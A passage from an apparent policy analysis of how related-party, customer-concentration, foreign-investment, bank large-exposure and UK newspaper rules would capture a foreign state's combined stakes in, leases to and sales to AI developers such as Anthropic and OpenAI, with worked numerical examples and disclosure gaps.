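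Anthropic might not have to disclose the Theseus leases even with GIC holding 6% of the class. If Theseus were an ordinary company and GIC owned less than 10% of it, that stake alone would not give GIC a reportable interest. GIC's share of Theseus is not public. If it were more than 10%, Anthropic would have to report the approximate value of the leases, including all the rent still due.

The partners announced Theseus, but without a related-party requirement they could choose what to disclose, and they left out the rent, lease length and terms for ending a lease. Those details would help investors judge whether GIC got an unusually good price and how easily Anthropic could leave. Item 404 would guarantee only some of the information needed to judge the price, and not enough to judge how easily Anthropic could leave, because a company does not have to report how long it would need to find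 another landlord.

There is no evidence that GIC has used these ties to influence Anthropic, or that the lease terms are unfair. A 5% threshold also has a reasonable purpose, since a holder of 2% seldom has enough power over managers to obtain a favourable contract, and Anthropic's founders and the trust could refuse one. But Item 404 measures power mainly through voting shares and official positions, and a landlord can have power without either.

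### A supplier with the same owner

Different problems arise when a state's fund passes the threshold but another of the state's companies supplies the developer. OpenAI is private, so Item 404 does not yet apply to it, but it could face these problems if it goes ahead with its planned listing in 2027.

If MGX owned 6% of a voting class of OpenAI's shares at that point, OpenAI would have to report deals in which MGX had a material interest. OpenAI rents data-centre capacity in Abu Dhabi from G42, but it would have to report a contract with G42 only if MGX stood to gain from it. If MGX owned no part of G42 and received none of the money, OpenAI could report MGX's share purchases and leave out the data-centre contract. Sheikh Tahnoon's role at both MGX and G42 would not automatically change this, because a board seat alone does not create a reportable interest.

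The answer could change if the government of Abu Dhabi counted as the beneficial owner of MGX's shares in OpenAI. Under American rules, the beneficial owner is whoever has the power to vote or sell the shares, even if they are registered in another name. The government would then be the related person, with an interest in contracts with companies it owned. But if a fund's own managers decide how to vote and when to sell, as Temasek says its managers do, the fund may be the only beneficial owner. OpenAI could then have little reason to look at the state's other companies.

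Investors who agree to act together can count as one holder. The UAE funds that discussed investing up to $10 billion in OpenAI as a syndicate might therefore have to combine their shares. This would make little difference, because $10 billion is only 0.8% of OpenAI at its November valuation of $1.25 trillion. Even with MGX's earlier purchases included, the funds might hold well under 5%.

IAS 24 would connect G42 to OpenAI more directly if OpenAI used international standards and Abu Dhabi had significant influence over OpenAI. The usual threshold for significant influence is a 20% stake, which would cost about $250 billion at the same valuation. Abu Dhabi could supply a large part of OpenAI's compute long before it owned 20% of the company.

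### The cost of a wider definition

A rule could close both gaps by treating every company linked to a state as related to a developer once any of that state's funds bought shares in the developer. Opponents of wider definitions object that this would bury readers in routine deals. A government may own an airline, a bank, hospitals and universities, and all of them may buy AI services. Suppose 300 such bodies each spend $150,000 a year with a developer, and one more rents the developer $2 billion of compute. At Item 404's threshold, the developer would have to describe all 301 relationships, although the first 300 would account for about 2% of the money.

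The developer would also have to find out who owned its customers and suppliers. This would be easy for a national oil company but harder for a data-centre business with a sovereign fund among its ten investors. Mistakes would be common, and a company that feared a penalty might list anything that looked even remotely connected.

Robert Garnett, a member of the board that revised IAS 24, dissented from the revision. In Better Regulation's *Dissent of Robert P Garnett*, he agreed that companies should not have to collect data on every normally priced deal just because the other party was related, but he objected to giving this relief only to government-related companies. He wanted every company, whoever owned it, to report its individually significant related-party deals.

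His approach suggests how a wider definition could work for state investors. A developer would list each large contract with companies under the same government, then give one total for the small ones. In the example above, it would list the $2 billion lease and report the $45 million of sales to 300 customers as a total. Regulators would still have to decide how large a stake should trigger the requirement. If any shareholding counted, a developer could have to investigate every company a government owned because its sovereign fund had bought a few thousand shares on the stock market.

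## Tests that add up exposure to one state

Several rules outside related-party law already treat companies under one government as a single party, or assess different kinds of ties together. Governments and standard-setters wrote them to protect investors, military secrets, banks and newspapers, among other things. The rules differ on which companies to group, what to count and what happens when the total is too high.

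### Customers above 10% of revenue

Accounting standards require a listed company to report when one customer provides 10% or more of its revenue. The American standard, ASC 280, counts a foreign government as a single customer, and does the same for a group of companies that the seller knows have the same controller.

Suppose a developer has revenue of $40 billion, and five companies under one foreign government each buy $900 million of its services. Each provides only 2.25% of revenue, but together they provide 11.25%, so the developer must report a customer of that size. It must give the amount and the part of its business that earned it, but it can leave out the customer's name, in which case investors would not learn that the customer was a government.

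The international standard, IFRS 8, has the same threshold but leaves more to the company's judgement. A company must consider how economically integrated a government's companies are when deciding whether to count them as one customer. The standard grouped them automatically until 2009, when the International Accounting Standards Board changed it in the same revision that exempted government-related companies from most related-party disclosures. A developer using IFRS 8 could reasonably decide that a state oil company and a state hospital buy AI services independently, and report neither.

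Both tests count only sales. A government that bought nothing but supplied half of a developer's compute would not appear in this disclosure.

### The security form for defence contractors

The US government considers more kinds of ties when a company wants to work with classified information. It checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), and the company starts the process by completing Standard Form 328.

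The U.S. government's *SF 328 Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025) has nine questions on topics including foreign owners, debts, contracts and revenue. A company must report if one foreign person provides 5% or more of its revenue or net income, or if foreign persons together provide 15%. It must also report managers who hold positions with foreign persons. The last question covers anything else that could let a foreign person influence the company in a way that threatens government information or contracts.

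The 2025 version of the form is stricter than the last. According to ClearanceJobs, the threshold for total foreign revenue used to be 30%, and the new form added grants and side letters (private agreements that supplement an investment contract). Companies whose foreign ownership reaches 5% must now total it by country, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *New, More Comprehensive Standard Form (SF) 328 (Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests)*. A company in which GIC and Temasek each hold 3% would therefore report 6% for Singapore.

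Jones reports in *FOCI and the SF-328* that the government revised the form again in February 2026 but kept the nine questions and the thresholds. A single "yes" triggers a review, and the company's staff cannot see classified material until the review ends favourably.

Reviewers have no formula for combining the answers. Under the regulation, as reproduced in eCFR, they must consider a list of factors "in the aggregate", including any record of espionage against American targets. They must also consider any power that a foreign interest holds but is not using. A small shareholding, a loan and a supply contract might therefore cause concern together even if none would alone. This approach is close to the critics' idea of accumulated dependence, but it relies on officials' judgement, so an outsider could not repeat the assessment and get the same answer.

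The 15% threshold would reveal little about a frontier developer. A company that sells AI services around the world probably gets more than 15% of its revenue abroad, so it would have to answer "yes" even if no single country accounted for a large share.

The Pentagon has proposed extending these checks to more of its contractors. In comments on the proposal, CODSIA (2026), a council of defence-industry associations, asked how officials would decide when the rule applied to commercial products and services, which make up most of what developers sell. CODSIA also asked the Pentagon not to hold contractors strictly liable for foreign influence over their subcontractors. A contractor may know little about who owns its suppliers, and a developer would have the same difficulty tracing who owns its data-centre landlords.

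### Foreign investment reviews

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national-security risk. One of its rules, in eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*, sets two thresholds. The investor must be acquiring at least 25% of the votes in an American business, and the governments of a single foreign state must hold at least 49% of the votes in the investor.

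If a deal meets both thresholds and the business involves critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, the parties must file a declaration at least 30 days before completing it, according to eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*. Investors from a few allied countries are exempt.

National and local governments count together, so the UAE's federal government would be in the same group as the governments of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The method for counting indirect ownership can also decide the result. Suppose a government owns 75% of company B, which owns 51% of company A, and A buys 30% of an American developer. B is A's parent company, so the rule treats B as owning all of A. The government's interest in A is then 75%, and the parties must file. If B owned only 49% of A and was not its parent, the government's interest would be much smaller:

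0.75 × 0.49 = 36.75%

For an investment fund, only the state's interest in the general partner or equivalent manager counts. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) explained that this party typically makes a fund's day-to-day decisions. If Abu Dhabi held at least 49% of the manager of MGX's fund, it would therefore have a substantial interest in the fund, even if the fund's pension-fund and other outside investors supplied most of the money.

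This rule would rarely apply to the leading American developers, because no state fund appears to hold close to 25% of the votes in any of them. It also seems to leave a gap, because two funds from the same state could each buy 13% of a developer without either reaching 25%.

A separate filing rule applies to critical technologies that need an export licence. FindLaw's *Voting interest for purposes of critical technology mandatory declarations* shows that this rule adds up the stakes that entities under one state hold in the investor, but not those they hold in the American business.

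CFIUS can address the two 13% purchases when it decides whether foreign investors control a company. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* requires it to consider whether the investors belong to a single foreign state or have an arrangement to act together. The regulation's examples show that investors' rights can matter more than the size of their stakes.

| Foreign investor's stake | Rights that come with it | Does the investor have control? |
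|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Can veto the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | Appoints one of seven directors and has standard minority protections | No |
| 20% | Has agreed to stay passive, apart from some standard minority protections | No |

CFIUS can also review a stake that gives no control. According to FindLaw's *Covered investment*, the stake must come with access to non-public technical information, a right to join or observe the board, or a role, beyond voting its shares, in certain important decisions. The regulation sets no minimum size, and in one of its examples a 4% stake qualifies because the investor can send an observer to board meetings. The Treasury Department considered exempting small deals but decided to judge each one on its facts.

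A state can avoid this test by investing passively in somebody else's fund. In an example in the eCFR, a foreign investor sits on a fund's advisory board but gets no technical information, board rights or say in the American company's decisions, so its indirect investment does not qualify. Because CFIUS reviews investments, a developer could also rent a large data centre from a Gulf government without a review.

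### The EU's count of foreign contributions

The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation of 2022 adds together money from investment and trade. It lets the European Commission check whether support from non-EU governments has given a company an unfair advantage in Europe.

Companies must notify the Commission before completing an acquisition if the target has EU turnover of at least €500 million and the companies involved have received more than €50 million in "financial contributions" from non-EU countries over the previous three years. These contributions include capital, loans, guarantees, tax breaks, and anything a government buys from the companies or sells to them. Dealings with a state-owned company also count if its actions can be attributed to the state.

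Suppose a developer wants to buy a European software company with a turnover of €600 million. Over three years, a Gulf state's fund has invested €20 million in the developer, the state's oil company has bought €15 million of AI services from it, and the state's data-centre company has charged it €25 million in rent. The total is €60 million, so the developer must notify the Commission, even though none of the three amounts exceeds the €50 million threshold on its own.

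The regulation can combine these ties because it measures each by the money involved. But the same €25 million of rent might pay for offices that the developer could leave next month or for the only building that can house its new chips. The merger threshold also adds together money from all non-EU governments, including the United States, so a $200 million Pentagon contract could put an American developer over the limit. Bidders for large public contracts count each country's money separately, with a threshold of €4 million over three years.

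Once the companies notify a deal, the Commission looks for subsidies that distort competition, and can impose conditions or block the deal. In November 2025 it approved ADNOC's purchase of the German chemicals company Covestro after ADNOC agreed to remove an unlimited state guarantee. A government that charges a developer the normal market rent is not subsidising it, even if the developer has no alternative.

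### How banks group connected borrowers

*Large exposures*, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international standard for banks, contains the most detailed method for grouping companies. It limits a bank's exposure to one borrower, or to one group of connected borrowers, to 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money that can absorb losses. With this limit, the bank should survive if its largest borrower suddenly fails. The limit is 15% for exposures between the world's most important banks.

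Banks must report any exposure of 10% or more to their supervisor, along with their 20 largest exposures of any size. A bank that goes over the limit must tell its supervisor immediately and correct the breach quickly. Besides loans, exposure includes items such as promises to lend in future, which a bank must convert into an equivalent amount of credit and add to the total.

#### Control and interdependence

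Two borrowers form a group if one controls the other, and a bank must assume control when one holds more than half of the other's votes. A smaller holding can also be enough for control. The bank must consider voting agreements, influence over board appointments, and contracts that let one company control another's management, such as a right to approve key decisions.

Two borrowers with different owners also form a group if financial trouble at one would probably cause trouble at the other. One indicator is that 50% or more of one borrower's annual receipts or spending comes from dealings with the other, as when a single tenant pays most of a landlord's rent. The bank must also consider guarantees, customers that would be hard to replace, and whether both borrowers get most of their funding from the same source.

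Suppose a bank with $100 billion of Tier 1 capital has lent $12 billion to a developer, $9 billion to the owner of its data centres and $6 billion to a company that leases it chips. The developer provides 70% of the data-centre owner's receipts and 60% of the leasing company's. Each loan is well below the 25% limit, but if the developer failed, the other two borrowers would probably struggle to repay as well. Together the loans come to 27% of the bank's capital, so the bank would have to reduce them by at least $2 billion.

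Even if the landlord meets the 50% indicator, the bank could leave it out of the group by showing its supervisor that the landlord could find other tenants within an appropriate time. The other two loans total $18 billion, so the bank would then meet the limit.

Banks must look for interdependence whenever their exposure to an individual borrower exceeds 5% of Tier 1 capital, but they don't have to do so for every small customer.

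#### The exception for states

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Exposure measurement* exempts exposures to governments and central banks from the 25% limit, although banks must still report the large ones. A bank also does not have to group two companies whose only connection is that the same government controls or economically supports them.

Suppose the bank in the example lends $20 billion to a country's state oil company and $20 billion to its state airline. If a private company controlled both, the bank would have to add the loans together, and the total would be 40% of its capital, far over the limit. Because the government controls them, the bank can treat them as two separate borrowers at 20% each. It would have to group them only if they had another connection, such as the oil company guaranteeing most of the airline's debts.

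The exception is easier to defend for loans than for political influence. A state airline can go bankrupt while the state oil company remains profitable, so one default does not make the other likely. But a government that wanted to punish a bank or a developer could give both companies the same instruction at once, regardless of their finances.

The exception would probably separate some of the companies that critics most want to group together. PIF owns 51% of HUMAIN, so control would connect them, unless PIF itself counted as part of the government. Aramco's 49% stake would not automatically connect it to HUMAIN. In Abu Dhabi, ADNOC and MGX would remain separate if the emirate was their only link.

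*EBA Guidelines on connected clients*, which RegAlert republished, gives European banks another way to avoid combining all of a country's state-controlled companies into one group. A bank can assess a separate group around each company that the central government directly controls.

### Britain's limit on state ownership of newspapers

A British rule on newspapers is much closer in purpose to protecting a developer's independence. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2024) requires the government to act when a merger would let a foreign power control or influence a newspaper's policy. An exception lets sovereign funds and similar state investors hold up to 15% of a newspaper owner's shares or votes as passive investments.

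The law stopped RedBird IMI, a mostly UAE-funded investment venture, from owning the *Telegraph*, according to Press Gazette. It does not prevent other foreign companies from buying newspapers. When the German media company Axel Springer agreed to buy the *Telegraph*, the responsible minister assessed the deal under the foreign-state rules and was not minded to intervene, according to a statement to the UK Parliament.

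The 15% limit applies to the combined holdings of all investors acting for one state. The UK government later added a combined limit for investors from different states. Its *Consultation on The draft Enterprise Act 2002* (2025) explained that several states could otherwise each buy 15% and together own most of a newspaper, even if all of them were passive investors. The government called this a remote risk. It could already combine the holdings of investors it suspected of acting together, but the new limit applies without evidence of coordination.

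When officials check whether one country's investors in a listed company meet the limit, they ignore another country's holding of 5% or less. If one state owns 12% of a listed newspaper company and another owns 4%, the first holding passes, but in a private company the two holdings would total 16% and break the limit. The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the draft Enterprise Act 2002* (2025) explained that the rules differ because listed companies often do not know who their small shareholders are, so an investor could break the limit without realising it.

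A state investor that directly acquires more than 5% but no more than 15% must notify the minister and publish details within 14 days. Otherwise, it loses the exception and the government must intervene. These duties apply to purchases from 31 January 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Further reforms to foreign state investment rules for UK newspapers*.

An investment below 15% still breaks the law if it gives a foreign power the right or ability to influence the newspaper's policy "to any extent". The government can therefore act against a 3% shareholder with a private agreement on editorial matters.

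The limit includes non-voting shares. The UK government's *Consultation on The Enterprise Act 2002* (2025) explained that a large non-voting holder might influence a newspaper through other shareholders. Counting non-voting shares is a sensible precaution for AI developers too, since Amazon and Google have considerable leverage over Anthropic without ordinary votes. The government decided that normal commercial loans would not usually count, but that officials should check whether a loan's terms give the lender influence.

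The 15% limit was partly a compromise. The previous government had proposed 5%, or 10% for some companies with other businesses. Newspaper groups wanted a higher limit to make investment easier, and ministers agreed to 15% because it was still below the level at which investors generally gain material influence under merger law. AI developers need far more capital than newspapers, so they would probably press even harder for a high limit.

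### The tests compared

| Rule | Who counts as one party | What counts | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASC 280 | A foreign government, or companies the seller knows share a controller | Sales | 10% of revenue | Company reports the amount but can omit the name |
| IFRS 8 | Companies with a shared controller; the seller judges whether a government's companies are one customer | Sales | 10% of revenue | As for ASC 280 |
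| FOCI form (SF-328) | Owners by country; for revenue, one foreign person or all of them | Ownership, revenue, debt, contracts and managers' foreign roles | 5% ownership; 5% of revenue from one foreign person or 15% from all | Security review |
| CFIUS "substantial interest" | National and local governments of one state | Votes in the investor and the American business | 49% of the investor, which must be acquiring 25% of the business | Declaration 30 days before completion |
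| CFIUS test for non-controlling stakes | The individual investor | Technical information, board rights and a role in decisions | No minimum stake | CFIUS can review the investment |
| EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation, for acquisitions | All non-EU governments | Investment, loans, guarantees, tax breaks, purchases and sales over three years | More than €50m, if the target's EU turnover is at least €500m | Notification, then possible conditions or a ban |
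| Basel large-exposures rule | Borrowers connected by control or interdependence, but not by a state alone | Loans and other credit exposure | 25% of Tier 1 capital | Bank must reduce its exposure |
| British newspaper limit | State investors from one country, and from all countries together, ignoring some small listed holdings | Shares or votes, including non-voting shares | 15% | Minister must intervene |

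### Deciding which companies act together

A rule for AI developers would need someone to decide whether MGX, G42 and ADNOC count as one party. ASC 280 leaves this decision to the company, which knows its own contracts but may not know who controls its customers. Under the Basel rule, the bank decides and its supervisor can disagree. Officials decide in CFIUS and British newspaper cases. They can draw on intelligence that a company does not have, but they may face pressure to protect relations with an ally.

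Common ownership is the easiest test to apply, but it can exaggerate how closely companies cooperate. During the British consultation, one respondent thought funds from the same country were unlikely to combine their influence. The government kept the grouping because a hostile state could otherwise spread its investment across several funds. This argument holds even if most state funds act independently, because a state trying to evade the limit would be the most likely to coordinate its funds.

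The example of the surveillance report shows how much coordination matters. In it, a 2% chance of losing $300 million was enough to stop a report worth $5 million. The state-controlled customer accounted for $60 million of the possible loss, and the fund and the data-centre company for the other $240 million. Suppose the government can certainly direct the customer, but the other two would join in only with probability *q*. The expected loss is then:

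0.02 × ($60 million + *q* × $240 million)

The expected loss exceeds $5 million only when *q* is above about 79%. If the fund and data-centre company were equally likely to obey or refuse the government, the expected loss would be $3.6 million and the developer would publish. A rule would overstate the pressure on the developer if it treated the three companies as one, and understate it if it treated them as separate.

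A workable test would group companies under the same government unless they could prove their independence. The Basel rule already lets banks treat companies with a common private controller as separate in exceptional cases, for instance because of safeguards in how the companies are run. Temasek could offer evidence that ministers do not direct its investments. MGX and G42 would have more difficulty because Sheikh Tahnoon has chaired both.

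The investor should have to provide this evidence, since a developer cannot inspect a sovereign fund's internal records. Britain's newspaper rule puts the duty to notify on the investor for holdings above 5%. Under the Basel standard, a bank that invests through a fund and cannot identify significant underlying assets generally has to count the unidentified exposures together, as if they all belonged to one unknown client. A developer could do the same with suppliers whose owners it cannot trace. Suppliers that wanted its business would then have a reason to name their owners.

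### Whether to group allied states

Existing rules differ on whether to add together the stakes of different countries. The British newspaper limit combines the stakes of all foreign states because it is meant to prevent foreign governments from owning most of a newspaper. CFIUS counts each state's stake separately and gives some allies easier treatment. In 2020 the Treasury Department chose Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom for this treatment because of their intelligence-sharing and defence-industry links with the United States.

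Neither approach settles whether the Gulf states should count as one group. They cooperate on many subjects, but Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain cut ties with Qatar in 2017 and blockaded it for more than three years. A developer that had fallen out with the UAE during that dispute might have found Qatar especially willing to invest. Treating the two states as one party would have hidden a real alternative source of funding.

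Data centres in different Gulf states face some of the same dangers. The Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged data centres in both the UAE and Bahrain, and a wider war could disable sites in several Gulf countries at once. A developer with 10% of its compute in each of three Gulf states has three landlords to bargain with, but could lose 30% of its compute in one war. A change in American export controls could also affect all three sites at once.

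How to group exposure depends on the risk being measured. For political leverage, it makes sense to group companies by state, and to combine states only when there is evidence that they coordinate. For the risk of war, sites should be grouped by region. A single figure for "Gulf exposure" would mix the two risks, and a reader could not tell whether the developer needed a friendlier site owner or a safer location.

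The FOCI form and the CFIUS tests cover only foreign parties, whether or not a state controls them. The British newspaper limit covers only foreign states, and the EU regulation leaves out EU governments. Leaving out the home government suits the purposes of these rules, but a useful test of a developer's independence would have to include it. The American government imposed the largest known political penalty on a frontier developer when it blacklisted Anthropic, and it may yet become a shareholder in OpenAI.

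### Whether shares, compute and revenue can be added

Percentages of different things cannot be meaningfully added, so the existing rules either avoid adding them or convert everything to money. The FOCI form has a separate threshold for each kind of tie, and officials then consider the ties together. The EU regulation adds up payments. The Basel rule measures what the bank could lose, which is closest to what a developer would need to know.

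A developer could estimate how much it would lose if a state ended all its ties at once. Suppose the developer has $30 billion in reserves and the state's data-centre company supplies 15% of its compute. Losing that compute would cost $300 million a month for the 12 months it would take to find a replacement. Losing the state's customers would cost $100 million a month for six months. If the state's fund refused to invest again, the developer would have to accept worse terms from other investors, which would cost $300 million.

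| Tie | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $300m × 12 months | $3.6bn |
| Customers | $100m × 6 months | $0.6bn |
| Future investment | One-off cost | $0.3bn |
| Total | | $4.5bn |

The total is 15% of the developer's reserves, which would be within a limit of 25% like the one for banks. But if the compute took 24 months to replace, the resulting loss would double to $7.2 billion. The total would rise to $8.1 billion, or 27% of reserves, and the developer would fail the test even though its contracts and the state's shareholding were the same. Anyone applying the test would therefore have to check the estimate of replacement time carefully, especially since the developer would have a reason to underestimate it.

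The losses also overlap. If the developer had used some of the lost compute to serve the customers it also lost, it would not need to replace all of that capacity, and $4.5 billion would be too high. If losing the data centre delayed a new model and alarmed other investors, $4.5 billion could be far too low. Banks face similar uncertainty, but a loan has a stated value that limits what the bank can lose, while there is no such limit on what a developer might lose by falling a year behind its competitors.

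A separate threshold for each resource would be cruder but easier to check. For example, a developer might have to report any state that provided 10% of its compute, revenue or new capital, after adding together the contributions of all the companies that state controlled. Officials could then examine the contracts behind the figures and how long each resource would take to replace. This would resemble the FOCI process. However, a state that provided 9% of all three would go unreported unless there was also a lower threshold for states with several kinds of tie.

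A hard limit would be riskier than a reporting rule while compute is scarce. If a developer could get no more than 25% of its compute from any one group, it might have to turn down capacity it could not find elsewhere. A limit that applied to all suppliers would also affect private companies before any Gulf state. SpaceX, for example, has a large share of Anthropic's compute contracts and could exceed the limit. Anthropic might then have to replace some of that capacity, and a Gulf data centre could be one of the few places with room.

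## What developers and state funds must disclose

Outsiders can add up a state's ties to a developer only if somebody publishes them. In the United States, what a developer must publish depends mainly on whether its shares are listed. The rules for listed companies exist to protect investors, so they mostly cover facts that affect the value of the shares. State funds publish some of their holdings, and the US government learns more through confidential reviews.

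### Large shareholders in a listed company

Item 403 of Regulation S-K requires a listed company, or one about to list, to publish a table of everyone it knows to own more than 5% of any class of voting shares. The table must also show directors' and senior executives' holdings, however small.

In an amended filing two days before trading began, Anthropic disclosed only two large shareholders apart from its founders, Amazon (14.7% of all shares) and Google (13.7%). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* reports that Anthropic named the state-linked investors GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority when it announced its September 2025 funding round. A spokesperson for MGX, another state-linked investor, told The National that the firm was one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors. None of the three has published how many shares it owns.

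### How large a stake could stay unnamed

The 5% test applies to each class of voting shares separately, so whether a holding passes it depends on how many Class A shares exist. Amazon's holding is 14.7% of all Anthropic's shares and 33.9% of Class N, according to Asianet Newsable. Class N must therefore make up about 43% of the total (14.7 ÷ 33.9), and Class A the other 57%.

The filing of 10 November showed about 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the offering, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. About 7.41 billion of those would be Class A. Anthropic then enlarged the offering from 801.4 million new shares to 956.4 million, as Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, reported. That brings Class A to about 7.57 billion shares. At the first-day close of $97.17, the largest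 stake that could stay out of the table was:

0.05 × 7.57 billion × $97.17 ≈ $36.8 billion

An investor could therefore own about 378 million Class A shares without Anthropic having to name it. The maximum value of such an undisclosed stake would rise to about $37.5 billion if the banks running the offering used their option to buy 147 million more shares.

The table compares this with two other ways of measuring 5%. It uses the total of about 13.20 billion shares after the enlargement, from Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026).

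| Shares counted | Number outstanding | 5% of them | Value at $97.17 | Does Item 403 require Anthropic to name a larger holder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 7.57bn | 378m | $36.8bn | Yes |
| Class N | 5.63bn | 282m | $27.4bn | No, whatever the size |
| Both classes | 13.20bn | 660m | $64.1bn | Only if the holder has more than 5% of Class A |

Class N shares ordinarily carry no vote, so an investor can hold any number of them without Item 403 requiring Anthropic to name it. If a state fund held 370 million Class A shares and 500 million Class N shares, it would own 6.6% of the company, worth about $85 billion, and Anthropic could still leave it out of the table.

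Anthropic named Amazon and Google although both hold only Class N shares. It had good reason to, since investors would want to know that two of its main suppliers owned more than a quarter of it. A company might have less reason to name a state fund that did not supply it directly.

Convertible debt can also keep part of an investor's position out of the ownership figures. Amazon's reported 14.7% stake, for example, excludes the shares it could get by converting its notes.

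The table implies that, if MGX held only Class A shares before the offering, it had less than 5% of the roughly 6.6 billion outstanding, or fewer than about 330 million. It bought more in the IPO, but its stake was probably still worth less than $37 billion at the first day's close.

### What large shareholders must file

Once a company is listed, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of its voting shares must usually file Schedule 13D with the SEC within five business days. The filer must disclose where the money came from, what it plans to do with the shares and who controls the filer, so a state fund would have to identify the government behind it.

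Investors who are not trying to influence control of the company can file a shorter form, Schedule 13G. Investors who passed 5% before the company listed also file Schedule 13G, within 45 days after the end of the quarter. If MGX ended the IPO with more than 5% of Class A, it would have until mid-February 2027 to report the stake.

Investors who act together in buying, holding, voting or selling shares count as a group, even without a written agreement, and the 5% test applies to their combined holding. Two funds with the same owner are not automatically a group, because they might make their decisions separately.

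Two Abu Dhabi funds, MGX and the Abu Dhabi Investment Council, own part of Anthropic, though the size of the Council's holding is unknown. If the Council held 172 million Class A shares, worth about $16.7 billion, the two funds would together reach 5% of the class even if MGX held only its minimum of about 206 million. They would have to report the combined stake if they acted as a group, or if one body had the power to vote or sell both funds' shares. Otherwise, two funds from the same emirate could each own 4.9% of Class A, together worth about $72 billion, and neither would have to file.

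Schedule 13D covers contracts about the developer's shares, such as an agreement on how to vote them. It does not require a fund to list data centres that its government's other companies rent to the developer.

### Contracts and risk factors

A company must file copies of its most important contracts under Item 601 of Regulation S-K. Contracts made in the ordinary course of business are generally exempt, unless the business substantially depends on them. The rule's examples of such dependence are contracts to sell the major part of a company's products or to buy the major part of the goods and services it needs.

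The filing requirement applies to each contract separately. Suppose five companies under one government each supply 12% of a developer's compute, for a total of 60%. The developer could reasonably decide that it does not substantially depend on any one of the five contracts, although losing them all would close most of its data centres. If one company supplied the whole 60%, the developer would almost certainly have to file the contract.

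Item 601 also covers ordinary contracts with shareholders named in the prospectus, unless the contracts are immaterial. A fund that stays below 5% keeps out of the ownership table, which also gives the developer one less reason to publish their contracts. A company that files a contract can still black out immaterial terms that it treats as confidential, and these often include prices.

Anthropic named its main compute suppliers in its prospectus, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) noted in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that the company did not name its five largest customers. Readers could therefore see that no Gulf state was among the main suppliers, but could not rule one out as a major customer.

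Companies must also describe the material risks of investing in them. Anthropic listed 88 risk factors over 93 pages. A draft prospectus that Reuters saw included a warning about the company's reliance on a few partners and suppliers (Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026)). A company can give a general warning like this without listing its ties to each government.

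Anthropic did not fill in the table of its contractual obligations until 2 November, 17 days before its shares began trading. The table was blank in the first draft it submitted confidentially to the SEC on 1 June, in five confidential amendments and in the public filing of 26 October, according to National Law Review. The public filing came 15 days before the company began presenting to investors, the minimum the SEC allows after a confidential review.

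### Foreign investors behind intermediaries

An ownership table can be accurate without showing where the money came from. Suppose ten foreign investors each put $300 million into a company in the Cayman Islands, which uses the money to buy $3 billion of a developer's shares. The developer's register lists one shareholder, the Cayman company. If that company's manager decides how to vote and when to sell the shares, the manager counts as the beneficial owner, and the ten investors need not appear anywhere.

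Investors in China used intermediaries to buy stakes in SpaceX before it listed. In *Before SpaceX IPO, investors in China secretly acquired stakes*, Elliott and Kaplan (2026) reported for ProPublica that one previously unknown investor had ties to Chinese military contractors. ProPublica had to go to court to get the information.

ProPublica described a separate case in 2025. In 2021, the Chinese company Leo Group committed $50 million to an American fund that planned to buy SpaceX shares. Leo, which was listed in Shenzhen, announced the investment there, and the deal fell apart after the announcement attracted attention. The public learned of it from Leo's filing in China because SpaceX, as a private company, did not have to publish a list of its shareholders.

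SpaceX's listing in June 2026 did not solve this problem. The company was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so an investor with 1% could have held $21 billion in shares without appearing in the ownership table. Investors this small have little voting power, but they might have received confidential information about a company that launches military satellites. Ties to military contractors do not prove that the Chinese government controls an investor.

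In February 2026, two senators wrote to the Pentagon to ask for a review of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) at SpaceX. The request made sense because SpaceX does classified work, which gives the Pentagon an authority that shareholders and journalists lack to ask who is behind an intermediary.

The same difficulty could arise at Anthropic. According to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, some investors who held shares before the IPO were offering them to others through special-purpose vehicles, companies set up to hold a single investment. Anthropic would know which vehicle owned the shares, but not necessarily who had paid for them.

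### What private developers disclose

OpenAI does not have to publish an ownership table, its main contracts or its risk factors while it remains private. When an American company sells shares privately, it usually files a short notice called Form D, which lists the amount raised, the number of investors, and the names of directors and executives, but not the investors' names. A 2021 federal law would have required many private companies to report their main owners to the Treasury in confidence, but the Treasury exempted American companies in 2025.

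Most of what outsiders know about state investment in OpenAI comes from press reports and announcements by the company and its investors. These sources usually show that a fund took part in a funding round, but not what it paid or what rights it received. OpenAI could privately agree to give a fund information about unreleased models, and outsiders might not learn of it.

Sometimes a listed investor discloses more than the developer does. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon did not disclose what percentage of Anthropic it owned before the IPO, but analysts used Amazon's public filings to estimate a stake in the mid-to-high teens. Amazon's accounts showed $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. MGX is unlisted and does not publish accounts like Amazon's, so outsiders cannot estimate its stake in OpenAI in the same way.

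OpenAI's planned listing would bring it under the same rules as Anthropic. Until then, OpenAI must disclose less than Anthropic about private funding from the UAE, even though it relies more on that funding.

### What only the government learns

When CFIUS reviews a foreign investment, it can ask the investor about its owners, its government ties and any side agreements with the developer. Federal law exempts the parties' filings from freedom-of-information requests and generally bars officials from publishing them. Officials can still disclose them in court proceedings, to Congress and to some allied governments, and the parties can publish the information themselves. CFIUS publishes an annual report with statistics by country, but it does not normally confirm that it has reviewed a particular deal.

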